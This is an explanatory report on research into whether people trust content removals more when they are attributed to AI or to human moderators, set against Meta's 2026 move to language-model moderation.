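# Do people trust moderation decisions more when they are attributed to AI or to humans?

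## What is being trusted when people trust a moderation decision?

Content moderation means enforcing a platform's rules on what its users post. A platform can remove a post, label it, show it to fewer people or penalise the account behind it. For years the large platforms split this work between software, which caught spam and obvious abuse in bulk, and paid reviewers, who judged what the software missed or could not settle. Now AI systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, decide many cases that used to reach a person.

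Researchers have been asking whether people find a removal fairer, more neutral, or easier to accept when they believe a machine made the decision. The answers vary a good deal, partly because people who say they trust a moderation decision may mean that they trust the rule, the person or program that applied it, the company behind both, or simply the result. Following one post through the process shows how these differ.

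### One post, from rule to appeal

Suppose a Facebook user writes a post containing a racial slur that targets their own group, and the post is taken down. *How review teams work*, a November 2024 page from Facebook's owner, Meta, treats this kind of post as a hard case because the same word can be hate speech from one person and self-empowerment from another.

A moderation decision applies a rule that someone wrote long before the post existed. At Meta, policy staff write the rules and maintain them in a public document called the Community Standards. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) uses the term industrial moderation for this arrangement, which operates at large scale, enforces well-defined rules, and separates the people who write the rules from those who apply them. Volunteer moderation, as on Reddit, is looser, and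 the same volunteers may both shape a community's norms and enforce them.

Then the post has to come to the platform's attention. Users of Facebook and Instagram produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content in the third quarter of 2025, too much for any workforce to read, and Meta removed less than 1% of it, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Another user may report the post, or software may find it by matching it against a database of banned material or by running it through a classifier, a program that scores how likely a post is to break a rule. If the score is above a threshold the platform has chosen, the platform treats the post as a violation. For posts that need a closer look, Meta has ranked the queue by the severity of the possible harm, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. By May 2025, Meta was also using language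 models to screen out some posts when it was "highly confident" that they broke no rule, which freed its reviewers for other work, according to OPB's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025).

Several kinds of actor can make the decision. Software may remove a post on its own. Under Meta's 2024 arrangement, posts that the software could not classify went to a reviewer with the right language and subject knowledge, who could refer them to specialists inside the company. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) notes that many of these reviewers worked for outside contractors such as Accenture. Contractors generally work under tight time limits and detailed instructions, with little room for discretion. On Reddit, the decision may come from a volunteer or from Automoderator, a program that volunteers use.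 Weibo and the game League of Legends have used juries of ordinary users.

After a post is removed, the person who posted it may get an explanation, while other users often see only a line where the post used to be. The explanation does not have to come from the person or system that made the decision. Since March 2026, Meta has been rolling out an AI support assistant that helps users see why a post was removed and how to appeal, whether a human or an AI removed it.

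The last step is the appeal, which at Meta has traditionally gone to human reviewers. A small number of disputes go on to the Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that reviews Meta's decisions.

### Meta's move to AI review in 2026

Meta (2026) announced on 19 March that it would deploy more advanced AI systems across its apps "over the next few years", wherever they consistently outperformed existing methods, and would rely less on outside contractors for this work. The written rules would not change. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) lists the tasks people will keep: writing the policies, training and checking the models, and making high-stakes decisions such as the final ruling on an appeal against a disabled account. Users can still appeal the removal of a single post, like the one with the slur, but Meta does not promise in either announcement that a person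 will hear that appeal. Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators* notes that many users already thought it was hard to get a person to review an appeal.

The change has been faster than "the next few years" suggested. *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise online, 2026) summarises a June Financial Times report that language models had already taken over half of all requests for human review. Meta planned to have AI handle 90% of tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. The newspaper's sources attributed the speed to the cost of Meta's investments in AI, which Meta denies.

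The Oversight Board welcomed the potential gains, including fewer wrongful removals, better explanations and less psychological harm to reviewers. But in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, it also asked for more data and independent oversight during the transition. The Board has since had confidential access to the new system. On 1 October 2026, it published *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, which opened a public consultation on issues including what platforms should tell users about AI enforcement and how appeals should work.

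*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports complaints that Meta employees made to the Guardian in November. They described "skeleton teams", some at half their former size, and AI that often missed nuance, especially in languages other than English. They said that posts were being wrongly removed and that users found it harder than before to get mistakes fixed. Meta rejected the charge and pointed to tests in which its AI made fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average. Both accounts could be true, because the average error rate can fall while errors become more common in a minority of cases. Posts that reclaim a slur, perhaps in a language few Meta staff speak, are a natural place to look for those errors.

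If a language model removed the post, the model had learned partly from human reviewers' earlier rulings on appeals, and Meta's staff had tested it and approved its use. A notice could defensibly credit "our technology" or, with a little stretching, "our team". The attribution, or source label, is what a platform tells people about who made a decision. It may be accurate, leave out most of the people and systems involved, or be false. Almost everything researchers know about public trust in AI moderation concerns reactions to these labels.

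### Removing a post and calling a claim false

Removal and fact-checking are both called moderation, but trusting them means accepting different things. Removing a post means applying a rule, and critics can object to the rule, to the interpretation of the post, or to the platform having that power at all. Labeling a claim false usually leaves the post up and makes a factual claim that readers can, in principle, check for themselves. Someone might resent a label they believe is correct, or be outraged by a removal without disputing any facts.

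Who makes the decision also varies. Professional fact-checkers did this work for Facebook in the United States until Meta ended the arrangement in 2025. On X, volunteers write Community Notes on posts, and X shows a note when raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. AI can contribute to this process without making the decision. *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025) reports an experiment modelled on Community Notes, in which AI-generated feedback stood in for feedback from readers of differing politics. A second group of 1,354 people rated the notes before and after revision. Because a person writes such a note and revises it with AI feedback, neither "human" nor "AI" alone describes it well.

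### What the surveys measure

Researchers have borrowed most of their vocabulary from studies of courts and workplaces. The table gives the main concepts, with sample statements that respondents rate by how far they agree. The statement on objectivity comes from Pan and colleagues, and the others come from the questionnaire in *Common sense or censorship* (Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues, 2021).

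| Concept | What the respondent is judging | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Whether the decision-maker is honest and means well | "I think the moderator is honest when evaluating posts" |
| Procedural fairness | Whether the way of reaching the decision was fair: impartial, consistent, open to correction | "The moderation process has followed ethical and moral standards." |
| Outcome fairness | Whether the decision was right for this post | "I think it was fair to remove the post." |
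| Perceived objectivity | Whether the decision-maker is impartial between people and viewpoints | The process "can be fair and impartial" |
| Perceived legitimacy | Whether the decision-maker has the right to decide | The moderator "has the right to evaluate posts that users make" |
| Perceived transparency | Whether users learn enough to understand the decision | "Users like me are provided with detailed information to understand the removal" |

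The person who wrote the slur post could well think that the system treats everyone alike and that Meta has every right to run it, but that the system got this post wrong.

In practice these concepts overlap. The item on objectivity also contains the word "fair", and Pan and colleagues deliberately left both words undefined to avoid steering respondents. Their measure of perceived legitimacy adds up five answers, each on a five-point scale: satisfaction with how the process handled the case, trust in the process, its fairness and impartiality, whether Facebook should keep using it, and whether it should be the authority that decides. The five answers were highly consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha, the usual index of such consistency, was 0.92 out of a possible 1). That is reassuring if the answers are meant to measure one underlying attitude, but it makes the concepts harder to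 tell apart. Because satisfaction counts toward the total, a respondent who simply liked the result also scores higher on "legitimacy". Pan and colleagues also analyzed each of the five answers separately and got consistent results.

A 2021 review of 83 studies of trust in AI-assisted decisions, described in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), found that researchers often defined trust incompletely or not at all. According to the review, the key elements of trust are an attitude, positive expectations and vulnerability, which means that the person who trusts stands to lose something if those expectations fail. Most people who answer a questionnaire about a stranger's deleted post have nothing to lose, so such surveys may measure something closer to approval than to trust in this full sense.

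All six concepts describe what people think, whereas normative legitimacy concerns whether a decision-maker's authority is justified, whatever people think of it. A survey therefore cannot settle whether Meta ought to have the power it has. Users may accept a system that wrongly deletes posts in languages they do not read, or reject a careful and accountable one because it ruled against their side.

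Courts and platforms care about perceived legitimacy because they regularly have to disappoint people. The standard example is Bush v. Gore, the US Supreme Court ruling that decided the 2000 presidential election. Compliance was swift, and the court's standing did not measurably suffer. The political scientist James Gibson, whose survey questions Pan and colleagues adapted, explains such episodes by diffuse support, a "reservoir of favorable attitudes or good will" that helps people put up with rulings they dislike. Stanford HAI's *Algorithms and the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation* (2022), which summarizes Pan and colleagues' research, extends the argument to social media, where acceptance can shape whether users believe they must follow a platform's rules. The analogy is imperfect because a court has the state behind it, while a user who rejects Facebook's authority can leave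 or open another account. If anything, that gives a platform more reason to want goodwill.

### How an attribution experiment works

To find out whether the label matters, researchers keep the decision the same and vary only what they tell people about its source. In April 2020, for example, Gonçalves and colleagues recruited 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal. Each participant read a short profane or hateful post, then saw the same post blurred, with a message that it had been removed for breaking the platform's guidelines. For half of the participants, the message attributed the removal to a human moderator, named John, Joost or Pedro depending on the country. For the other half, it attributed the removal to an algorithm called ModerHate. The message also included either no explanation, a link to the guidelines, or the specific reason for the removal. The researchers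 randomly assigned each participant to one of the twelve resulting versions.

Participants then rated the decision on seven-point scales. Because they were assigned to groups at random, those who read about John should resemble those who read about ModerHate in age, politics and everything else. Any difference between the groups' average ratings that is larger than chance would produce is therefore the effect of the label.

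Pan and colleagues compared each participant's responses to different decision-makers. They showed 93 American Facebook users four decisions each, one from a paid contractor, one from an algorithm, one from an expert panel and one from a jury of users. The study apparently took place in 2020, since they based participants' pay on that year's minimum wage. They also randomised the outcome, so some participants saw a post taken down while others saw the same post left up. This let them separate the effect of who decided from the effect of agreeing with the decision.

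Randomisation supports sound conclusions only about the comparison the researchers built. "ModerHate" differs from "John" in more than being a machine, since its name also indicates its purpose, and neither actually removed anything. Pan and colleagues used nine real Facebook posts that had sharply divided an earlier group of participants, but they invented the moderation decisions and told participants so only at the end. Gonçalves and colleagues named no platform, which keeps opinions about Facebook out of the ratings but makes the scenario less realistic. Their algorithm had also correctly identified obvious profanity or hate speech. They acknowledge that people might judge it differently if its success were in doubt, because people tend to punish algorithms heavily for mistakes.

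The participants were also bystanders who saw someone else's post moderated. This is a reasonable way to measure public acceptance, since most users never take part in a moderation dispute, and Gonçalves and colleagues point out that prompting people to write hate speech in order to delete it would raise ethical problems. But the person who wrote the slur post has a stake that no bystander has, and may react more strongly or in the opposite direction.

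The results also depend on who takes part. Pan and colleagues recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and their sample was better educated than the American public. Gonçalves and colleagues used a commercial panel matched to each country's internet users, then dropped 1,733 of the 4,603 people who had started, mostly because they didn't answer or failed an attention check. This is sensible practice, but the remaining participants read the notice more carefully than someone scrolling on a phone would. Nearly all research on whether people find algorithms fair comes from Western democracies, so it includes few speakers of less common languages, the people Meta's own staff worry about most.

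Exposure is also brief. A participant sees one notice, or four, and judges within minutes, whereas a Facebook user forms a view over years of removals, failed appeals and news stories. The early experiments also date from a different period. In April 2020 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, was arguing that the automated moderation platforms had adopted in the pandemic should be temporary. York and McSherry (2026), writing for the same group, concede in their title, *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, that it is permanent. The people who rated ModerHate had never used ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022, and they probably pictured an algorithm much cruder than the systems that now moderate posts.

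## Do people rate a removal differently when they are told AI made it?

Experiments that attribute the same kind of moderation decision to either a human or AI have had mixed results. Of the main ones, two found little or no difference, two found that people prefer humans, and one found that the preference depended on how obvious the offence was. None found that people generally trusted AI more. The ModerHate experiment is a good place to start because the researchers ran it in three countries and registered their predictions before collecting the data.

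### John and ModerHate

Gonçalves and colleagues predicted that participants would find the algorithm, ModerHate, less trustworthy, less transparent and less legitimate than the human moderator, John. They reasoned that human moderators were more familiar and that few users can see how an algorithm reaches its decisions. They also predicted a difference in perceived fairness, but not its direction.

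Participants gave removals attributed to AI and to humans nearly the same ratings for outcome fairness, procedural fairness, legitimacy and trust, with differences too small to distinguish from chance. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people who got no reason for the removal rated the algorithm as more transparent than the human moderator.

The content of the post mattered far more than the label. Participants rated removing hate speech as fairer than removing profanity, by 1.24 points on the seven-point scale in the United States, 1.13 in the Netherlands and 0.80 in Portugal.

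How firm is "no difference"? Take trust. The model estimates the effect of the human label at −0.07, with a standard error of 0.09. The algorithm is the baseline, so the minus sign means that people trusted John very slightly less than ModerHate. The standard error measures how far the estimate would typically move if the researchers repeated the experiment with new participants. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side:

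−0.07 ± 1.96 × 0.09 = −0.07 ± 0.18, or from −0.25 to +0.11.

The interval runs from about a tenth of a point in favor of the human to about a quarter of a point in favor of the algorithm, so the data are consistent with no difference. Individual answers had a standard deviation of 1.29, so even a quarter-point difference would be only about a fifth of a standard deviation.

However, −0.07 applies only to the reference condition, a profane post removed with no explanation. The model contains interaction terms, which let the effect of the label change with the type of post and the explanation, so the effect in any other condition is −0.07 plus the matching interaction terms. For a hateful post removed with a specific reason, that gives −0.07 + 0.04 + 0.24 = +0.21, which means higher trust in the human. The table shows trust in the human minus trust in the algorithm for all six combinations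 of post type and explanation.

| Post | No reason | Link to guidelines | Specific reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | −0.07 | +0.12 | +0.17 |
| Hate speech | −0.03 | +0.16 | +0.21 |

The model assumes that the label has the same effect in every country, so these figures apply to all three. Their average is +0.09. With roughly 1,435 people per label and a standard deviation of 1.29, the margin of error on a simple difference in trust would also be about 0.09, so the average is at the edge of what this experiment could detect. This suggests that people trusted the human between 0 and 0.2 points more, and that any advantage came when the notice included an explanation. Among the interaction terms for trust, only the one for a specific reason (0.24, with a standard error of 0.11) is statistically significant by itself.

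### What the explanation did

The algorithm scored higher than the human on transparency only when the notice gave no reason, with model estimates of 4.90 for the algorithm and 4.66 for the human. The two were level when the notice linked to the guidelines (5.00 and 5.02), and they scored 5.26 and 5.33 when it gave a specific reason. A specific reason raised the human's score about twice as much as the algorithm's, although the researchers had expected it to help the algorithm more because people find an algorithm's workings harder to guess.

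The algorithm's advantage may come from its name, since "ModerHate" gives readers some idea of why the post was removed and "John" gives them none. Once the notice states a reason, the name adds little. If this is right, an algorithm with a blander name might have had no advantage. Gonçalves and colleagues argue more generally that information about a decision takes the place of information about who made it. Whatever the cause, telling people the reason changed their ratings of transparency more than telling them who decided.

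When an algorithm removed a profane post, giving only a link to the guidelines, as platforms commonly do, lowered ratings of outcome fairness by 0.28 and trust by 0.26 compared with giving no explanation. When a human removed it, the link changed these ratings by only +0.01 and −0.07. Gonçalves and colleagues suggest that people expect an algorithm to tailor its response to them and are disappointed by a generic page of rules. This is a guess, because they did not measure what participants expected. Participants could equally have seen the link as a way of avoiding the question.

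Guidelines had a different effect in *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*. Shim and Jhaver (2024) had 2,936 Americans report inappropriate posts through one of 54 versions of a reporting form, and forms that displayed the guidelines made the process seem more transparent. Timing could explain the difference, since someone filling in a report needs to know the rules, whereas someone looking at a deleted post wants to know which rule it broke. Shim and Jhaver also told some participants that a human would review the report and others that a bot would, predicting that a bot would seem more consistent and a human more willing to listen. The effects they highlight came from the guidelines and a text box for comments, not from the reviewer's identity. In their written answers, participants asked whether the reviewers were politically neutral.

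### A different account of Portugal

In *How the Public Views Deletion of Offensive Comments*, a plain-language report from the ModerHate project, Masullo, Gonçalves and colleagues (2021) report that the label made no difference in the United States or the Netherlands, but Portuguese participants rated deletions by a human as fairer and more legitimate than deletions by an algorithm. According to the journal article, however, the conclusions are robust across all three countries.

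Both accounts can be true, because a gap may be statistically significant in one country and not in the other two even though the countries do not reliably differ from one another. Gonçalves and colleagues checked for such differences by letting every effect vary by country. They found only one significant difference, for hate speech in Portugal, where the type of post mattered less. The Portuguese preference for humans is therefore tentative evidence from 993 people that deserves a second test. Portuguese participants also rated removals as fairer than Americans did, by 0.67 points, although the researchers had thought that memories of censorship under the dictatorship, which ended in 1974, might make people there wary of deletion.

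Facebook paid for the project through an unrestricted gift. The researchers report that the company had no part in designing, running or writing up the study.

### When the comment is ambiguous

The ModerHate experiment used only clear offences. Ozanne, Bhandari and colleagues (2022), in *Shall AI moderators be made visible?*, also tested a harder case, in a more lifelike setting. The researchers asked nearly 400 people to try out what they said was a new social network for sharing pictures of food, logging in at least twice a day for two days. The other "users" were bots on Truman, a Cornell University research platform that imitates the posts, likes and comments of a real site.

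During those two days, each participant saw a harassing comment from one bot to another, along with a sign that it had been moderated. The comment was either clearly harsh or ambiguously worded, and the site attributed the moderation to other users, to an automated system, or to no one in particular, which made six versions.

Participants trusted the decision less when the site attributed it to AI than when it attributed it to other users. They also saw the system as less accountable, meaning they were less convinced it acted in the best interest of all users. Both gaps were largest for the ambiguous comment. According to Cornell's account of the study on Newswise, the difference appeared only for ambiguous comments. For clear harassment, participants trusted AI, humans and an unnamed source about equally.

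Ratings of fairness and objectivity did not differ, nor did participants' confidence that they understood the process. People can apparently think an AI moderator is as impartial as a human one and still doubt that it got a particular comment right. Ozanne argues that ambiguity revives people's existing suspicion that machines make mistakes. A clear insult leaves little room for error, so people have little reason to ask who judged it.

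The experiment was small for its purpose, with nearly 400 people split across six versions, or about 65 each. At that size, a difference between two versions has to reach roughly a third of a standard deviation to be statistically significant. The finding of "about the same" for clear comments could therefore hide a gap larger than any in the ModerHate experiment. The human label also differed, since John worked for the platform, whereas Ozanne and colleagues compared AI with fellow users. Part of the gap may therefore reflect a preference for judgment by peers. The paper appeared in 2022, so its participants had almost certainly never used ChatGPT.

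### When humans and AI decide together

Wang and Kim (2023), in *Content Moderation on Social Media*, added a third label for decisions that humans and AI made together, as did the experiment in *When AI moderates online content*. Their 478 participants judged the removal of hate speech against Muslims or gay people, and only some read an explanation for the removal.

Overall, participants found the removals about equally trustworthy, and were about equally willing to accept them, whether the label credited AI, a human or both. They trusted joint decisions more than decisions by humans alone only when the removal came with an explanation and the target was Muslims. In that case, the added trust made them more willing to accept the result.

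The evidence is too weak to conclude that platforms should advertise their human-AI teams. The effect appeared only when the removal came with an explanation, and only for a particular target group, so chance could easily have produced it. Wang and Kim give no reason in their abstract why the group should matter. The finding that the label made no overall difference is more reliable, although each of the six combinations of label and explanation had only about 80 people. The paper came out in May 2023, so Wang and Kim probably collected their data before chatbots were common.

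### Experiments in which people preferred humans

Six preregistered experiments, published in June 2021, tested the label on 6,728 people in the United States, Spain and Poland. The researchers had expected AI to have an advantage because, in a suspicious political climate, people might see a machine as less biased than a person. In the scenarios, a human, an AI or a human assisted by AI moderated, wrote or recommended content. Participants rated the human as more just than the AI in every type of scenario except recommending news. Results were similar in all three countries.

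Wiesner (2026), in *Tackling (misleading) incivility online*, found a similar preference in Austria. In her factorial survey, 572 people rated short scenarios that randomly combined several features, which let her estimate how much each feature affected the ratings. The scenarios varied the offence (an insult or misinformation), the moderator (human or AI), whether the moderator gave an explanation, and the response (deletion, a warning label, a reminder of the guidelines or a reply arguing against the comment). The sample was representative of Austrian internet users, aged 18 to 69 according to Barr's University of Vienna summary, *Tackling misleading incivility online*.

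In Wiesner's study, respondents accepted moderation by humans more readily than moderation by AI. They generally wanted insults deleted, but for misinformation they preferred a response that engaged with the comment. Their politics and views on censorship also affected what they would accept. All the comments were legal under free-speech law, so deleting them was a choice by the platform that reasonable people may disagree with.

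A survey experiment in *Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"* (Kreps, George and colleagues, 2023) gives an idea of how strongly people can resist AI when they have only a general description of it. In October 2022, the researchers asked 1,008 Americans about AI in armed drones, driverless cars and content moderation. Each respondent in the main groups read about one of these uses, with AI either enhancing or replacing human judgment. A control group read only that advances in AI had led to new technologies.

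Content moderation did worse than the other uses of AI, including armed drones. Describing AI moderation as a substitute for human judgment lowered trust by about 19% and support by about 18% compared with the control group. When AI was described as enhancing human judgment, the gaps were smaller, at about 8% for trust and 9% for support.

### Asking people who should moderate

In January 2025, the polling company YouGov asked 1,156 American adults how they would like platforms to moderate, without asking about any particular post. A quarter chose a team of humans who find and remove violations, and another 22% wanted users to report posts and a team of moderators to review the reports. Together, 47% chose an option in which people make the decision. Only 17% chose an automated system, about as many as wanted almost no moderation (16%).

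The same poll suggests that much of the distrust is about the companies. Half of respondents thought platforms wrongly remove acceptable content at least somewhat often, and 57% thought social media companies apply their rules on fact-checking or censorship with bias. People who believe this have little reason to trust a decision more because an employee made it.

Opinion of AI decisions in general is no more favorable. When YouGov (2026) polled 1,099 Americans between 31 March and 2 April, 32% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make unbiased decisions, and 56% trusted it little or not at all. Only 10% thought AI was better than professionals at judging court cases, while 57% thought it was worse. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, a survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026, found that fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision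 without human supervision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or medical priority. Neither survey asked about deleted posts, which most people would probably consider much less serious than parole decisions.

International surveys more often ask which institution should be responsible for moderation. The University of Oxford's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms, global survey shows* draws on about 13,500 people in ten countries, questioned in October and November 2024. Of these, 35% said platforms should be responsible, 31% said citizens and 30% said governments. The Reuters Institute's *Most people want platforms (not governments) to be responsible for moderating content* reports another 2024 survey, covering eight countries, in which most people preferred platforms to governments. These preferences don't show whether people care if a platform uses software to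 moderate.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Data from | Participants | What they judged | Human compared with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gonçalves and colleagues | April 2020 | 2,870 in the US, the Netherlands and Portugal | Deletion of one clearly offensive post | No difference in fairness, legitimacy or trust; AI more transparent when no reason given |
| Six experiments in the US, Spain and Poland | Before June 2021 | 6,728 | Scenarios of moderating, writing and recommending | Human more just, except for recommending news |
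| Ozanne and colleagues | 2022 or earlier | Nearly 400 | Moderated comment on a simulated site | AI less trusted, above all for ambiguous comments; no difference in fairness or objectivity |
| Kreps and colleagues | October 2022 | 1,008 in the US | General descriptions of AI uses | Lower trust when AI replaces human judgment than when it assists |
| Wang and Kim | Early 2023 or before | 478 | Removal of hate speech | No overall difference |
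| Wiesner | Published 2026 | 572 in Austria | Scenarios with uncivil but legal comments | Human more accepted |

Studies already disagreed before ChatGPT was released, so that disagreement can't be due to chatbots changing what people imagine when they read "AI". People saw no difference between AI and humans in April 2020, preferred humans in experiments published a year later, and distrusted AI mainly over ambiguous comments in a paper from 2022.

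Americans' trust in AI has not obviously grown with their use of it. According to Rutgers, the share who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72% in the summer of 2026, while confidence that AI acts in the public interest stayed at about 46%. Over the same period, Democrats' confidence fell from 56% to 44% and Republicans' rose from 45% to 56%. A new ModerHate experiment might therefore find the same small average effect as in 2020 even if people had changed their minds in opposite directions. Gonçalves and colleagues offered their data as a baseline for that kind of comparison, and repeating the experiment with the same wording in the same countries would be more useful than another new design.

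The results depend more on how the question is asked. When people judged one specific removal, as in the experiments by Gonçalves and by Wang, the label made little difference. When they judged scenarios or general descriptions, they preferred humans. Someone who has just seen a vile comment removed is mostly judging the comment. Someone asked whether AI should replace human moderators may also be thinking about lost jobs, the company's power, or future mistakes that nobody will correct. A poll question also presents the human and the machine together, whereas participants who read about the AI moderator ModerHate did not read about the human moderator John.

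Another part of Kreps and colleagues' survey suggests that the amount of detail matters. Each respondent rated four hypothetical uses of AI, which varied randomly in field, degree of human control and accuracy. In this part, people trusted AI in content moderation about as much as AI in cars. Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.12 points on a five-point scale compared with human control, while an accuracy of 99% instead of 85% raised it by 0.37. Shared control made no difference. The two parts of the survey used different designs, so their results are not directly comparable. Still, stated accuracy seems to affect trust more than the absence of a human does, at least among people who believe the figure.

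This explanation doesn't account for Ozanne and colleagues' result, because their participants saw a specific decision on a site they were using and still trusted AI less. Ambiguity explains that result better. It also has the strongest evidence, since the researchers varied it directly while keeping everything else the same. It fits several other results too, since the offences in the ModerHate experiment were obvious, while Wiesner's comments were legal and the 2021 scenarios came from contested politics.

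In the one result against this, Gonçalves and colleagues found that people did not prefer a human moderator for hate speech. They had predicted a preference because identifying hate speech takes more judgment than spotting a swear word. But their test was weak. The hateful and profane messages differed less than their labels suggest, since people in a pretest rated the presence of hate speech at 4.35 in the hateful message and 3.66 in the profane one. The test also didn't include an ambiguous post.

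Bystanders rarely complain to platforms about the removal of obvious abuse, and the evidence suggests that people will accept an AI's decision to remove it about as readily as a human's. Slurs that people use about their own group are different, because a reader can't tell from the words alone whether the decision was correct. As Meta's language models take over more of its human reviewers' work, they will decide more of the posts on which Ozanne's participants trusted AI least.

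## Does it matter more who decided, or whether one agrees with the decision?

In the ModerHate experiment, the type of post removed affected people's ratings far more than whether the decision was labeled "human" or "algorithm". That suggests people care more about the result than about who decided. But almost everyone wants obvious hate speech removed, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when people dislike the result. To test that, researchers need to use posts that people disagree about and find out what each participant wants before revealing the decision.

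### Posts that split people down the middle

Pan and colleagues went looking for such posts. They gathered 58 from public Facebook groups, little-read news articles and the Plain View Project, a journalistic database of posts by police officers. Then they asked 56 people how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 5, that each post should come down, and gave every post a disagreement score:

disagreement = standard deviation of the answers − distance of the median answer from 3

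A post scores high only if opinions are far apart and neither side dominates. The researchers kept nine posts, three each for incitement to violence, hate speech and misinformation. One was included by mistake, but leaving it out barely changed the effect sizes. For the typical post they kept, the median answer was neutral and the standard deviation was 1.5, compared with 2 if half the group had answered 1 and the other half 5.

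The 93 participants in the main study, which probably ran in 2020, first gave their own view of each post. They then learned what had supposedly happened to it and read a short description of who had decided. This was a contractor who had attended a training workshop, an algorithm that Facebook's engineers had built and trained on examples of posts that broke the rules, a jury of six randomly chosen users, or a panel of six experts in content moderation, human rights and digital rights. The jury and the panel had each discussed the post by video and reached a unanimous verdict.

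Pan and colleagues expected the jury to do best because it is democratic and independent of Facebook, but it did not. They also expected the algorithm to beat the contractor because people would see it as impartial, but it did not do so either.

| Decider | Legitimacy score, compared with the average of all four | Named most trustworthy | Named least trustworthy | Named most impartial | Named least impartial |
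|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | +1.14 | 41% | 9% | 28% | 8% |
| Contractor | +0.09 | 14% | 35% | 9% | 46% |
| Jury of users | −0.55 | 28% | 27% | 18% | 36% |
| Algorithm | −0.68 | 30% | 34% | 51% | 13% |

The legitimacy score is the sum of five answers worth 1 to 5 points each, so it runs from 5 to 25. Experts scored 1.81 points higher than the algorithm and 1.68 points higher than the jury. The other differences, including the experts' 1.02-point lead over contractors, were not statistically significant. The algorithm scored 0.78 points lower than contractors, with a standard error of 0.60, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 points lower to 0.4 points higher. With only 93 participants, the study was too small to tell those two apart.

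The expert panel probably didn't win just because it was a group, since the jury was the same size and deliberated in the same way but scored about the same as the algorithm. In their written answers, 42% of participants argued that groups can be more trustworthy or impartial than single moderators, but 30% worried that jurors would impose their own views, and 26% that nobody had vetted them properly. Participants also saw the panel and the jury as more independent of Facebook. A quarter thought contractors would carry out the company's agenda and biases, and 16% worried that the algorithm could have those biases programmed into it, while only 2% had similar concerns about experts or jurors. The researchers had expected independence to matter a lot, but only 8% of those who picked the experts as most impartial gave it as a reason.

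The rankings come from the end of the survey, when participants compared all four deciders. About half (51%) called the algorithm the most impartial, but only 30% called it the most trustworthy, and slightly more called it the least trustworthy. The 51% is hard to interpret, though, because when the same people rated one decision at a time, they gave the algorithm the lowest marks of the four on whether it "can be fair and impartial", 0.40 points below the experts on a five-point scale. Pan and colleagues noticed a similar mismatch for contractors and attributed it either to chance or to the difference between rating one process alone and comparing four.

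### What a step of agreement is worth

Pan and colleagues measured outcome alignment on a five-point scale by comparing each participant's stated preference with the decision. Someone who strongly wanted a post removed scored highest if it came down and lowest if it stayed up, while someone with no opinion scored in the middle either way. Because the outcomes were random, the effect of agreement can't simply come from easygoing people both agreeing with decisions and approving of whoever makes them.

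Each step up this scale added 1.87 points to the legitimacy score. A user who strongly agrees is four steps away from one who strongly disagrees:

4 × 1.87 ≈ 7.5 points

Pan and colleagues estimated that legitimacy ratings differed by about 7.4 points, out of a possible range of 20, between participants who most agreed with a decision and those who most disagreed. That is about four times the gap between the best-rated and worst-rated deciders. Replacing the algorithm with a panel of experts raised legitimacy about as much as moving a participant one step along the scale of agreement, say from neutral to mildly pleased.

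This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of agreement, since few people are at either extreme. A standard deviation of 1.5 steps better reflects how much people typically differ. It corresponds to 2.8 points, still more than the 1.81 between experts and the algorithm. The researchers also chose posts that divide people. Nearly everyone agrees with removing ordinary spam, so agreement would matter much less there, and who decided could account for more of the remaining differences.

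A second reservation is that the score includes satisfaction with how the process handled the decision, an item that agreement moved about twice as much as any other (0.66 points per step, against 0.27 to 0.34). Without that item, going from one extreme of agreement to the other changes the score by 4.9 points (1.23 per step), still about three times the gap of roughly 1.5 between experts and the algorithm. Many participants justified their ratings entirely by what they thought of the post and of the moderation decision, which the researchers had picked at random.

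A respected decider might still be useful if people who disagreed with a decision minded it less when it came from that decider. Pan and colleagues tested this by letting the effect of agreement vary from one decider to another. The differences were small and within the range of chance, and the estimate for the expert panel went in the opposite direction, with agreement mattering slightly more than average. People rated experts higher whether or not they agreed with the decision. So on a post that divides users evenly, handing the decision to experts raises ratings on both sides by nearly two points and leaves the gap between them the same. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest reduction in the effect of agreement. Still, Pan and colleagues describe a "catch-22" in which a decision that wins goodwill from some users may lose as much from others.

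### An appeal helps the people who won

A preregistered experiment on TikTok users in two more conservative countries suggests that this is not limited to American Facebook users. *Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation* reports a survey of 304 people in Indonesia and 303 in Pakistan about posts that were morally, emotionally or politically charged. The abstract does not date the survey. The experiment varied who made the decision (an algorithm, human moderators, a government agency or a civil society organization), whether users could contest it, and whether it matched what the participant wanted.

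Agreement with the decision had the most consistent effect on perceived legitimacy in both countries. Who decided, and whether users could contest the decision, had little effect of their own, with marginal benefits in Indonesia only. According to Liu's Oxford thesis, *Content moderation, platform governance, and legitimacy*, which covers TikTok in the same two countries, governments politicize moderation while TikTok presents it as non-political, so nobody is clearly accountable. One might expect users in that setting to care a good deal about who decides, so it is striking that it mattered so little whether a government or an algorithm was in charge.

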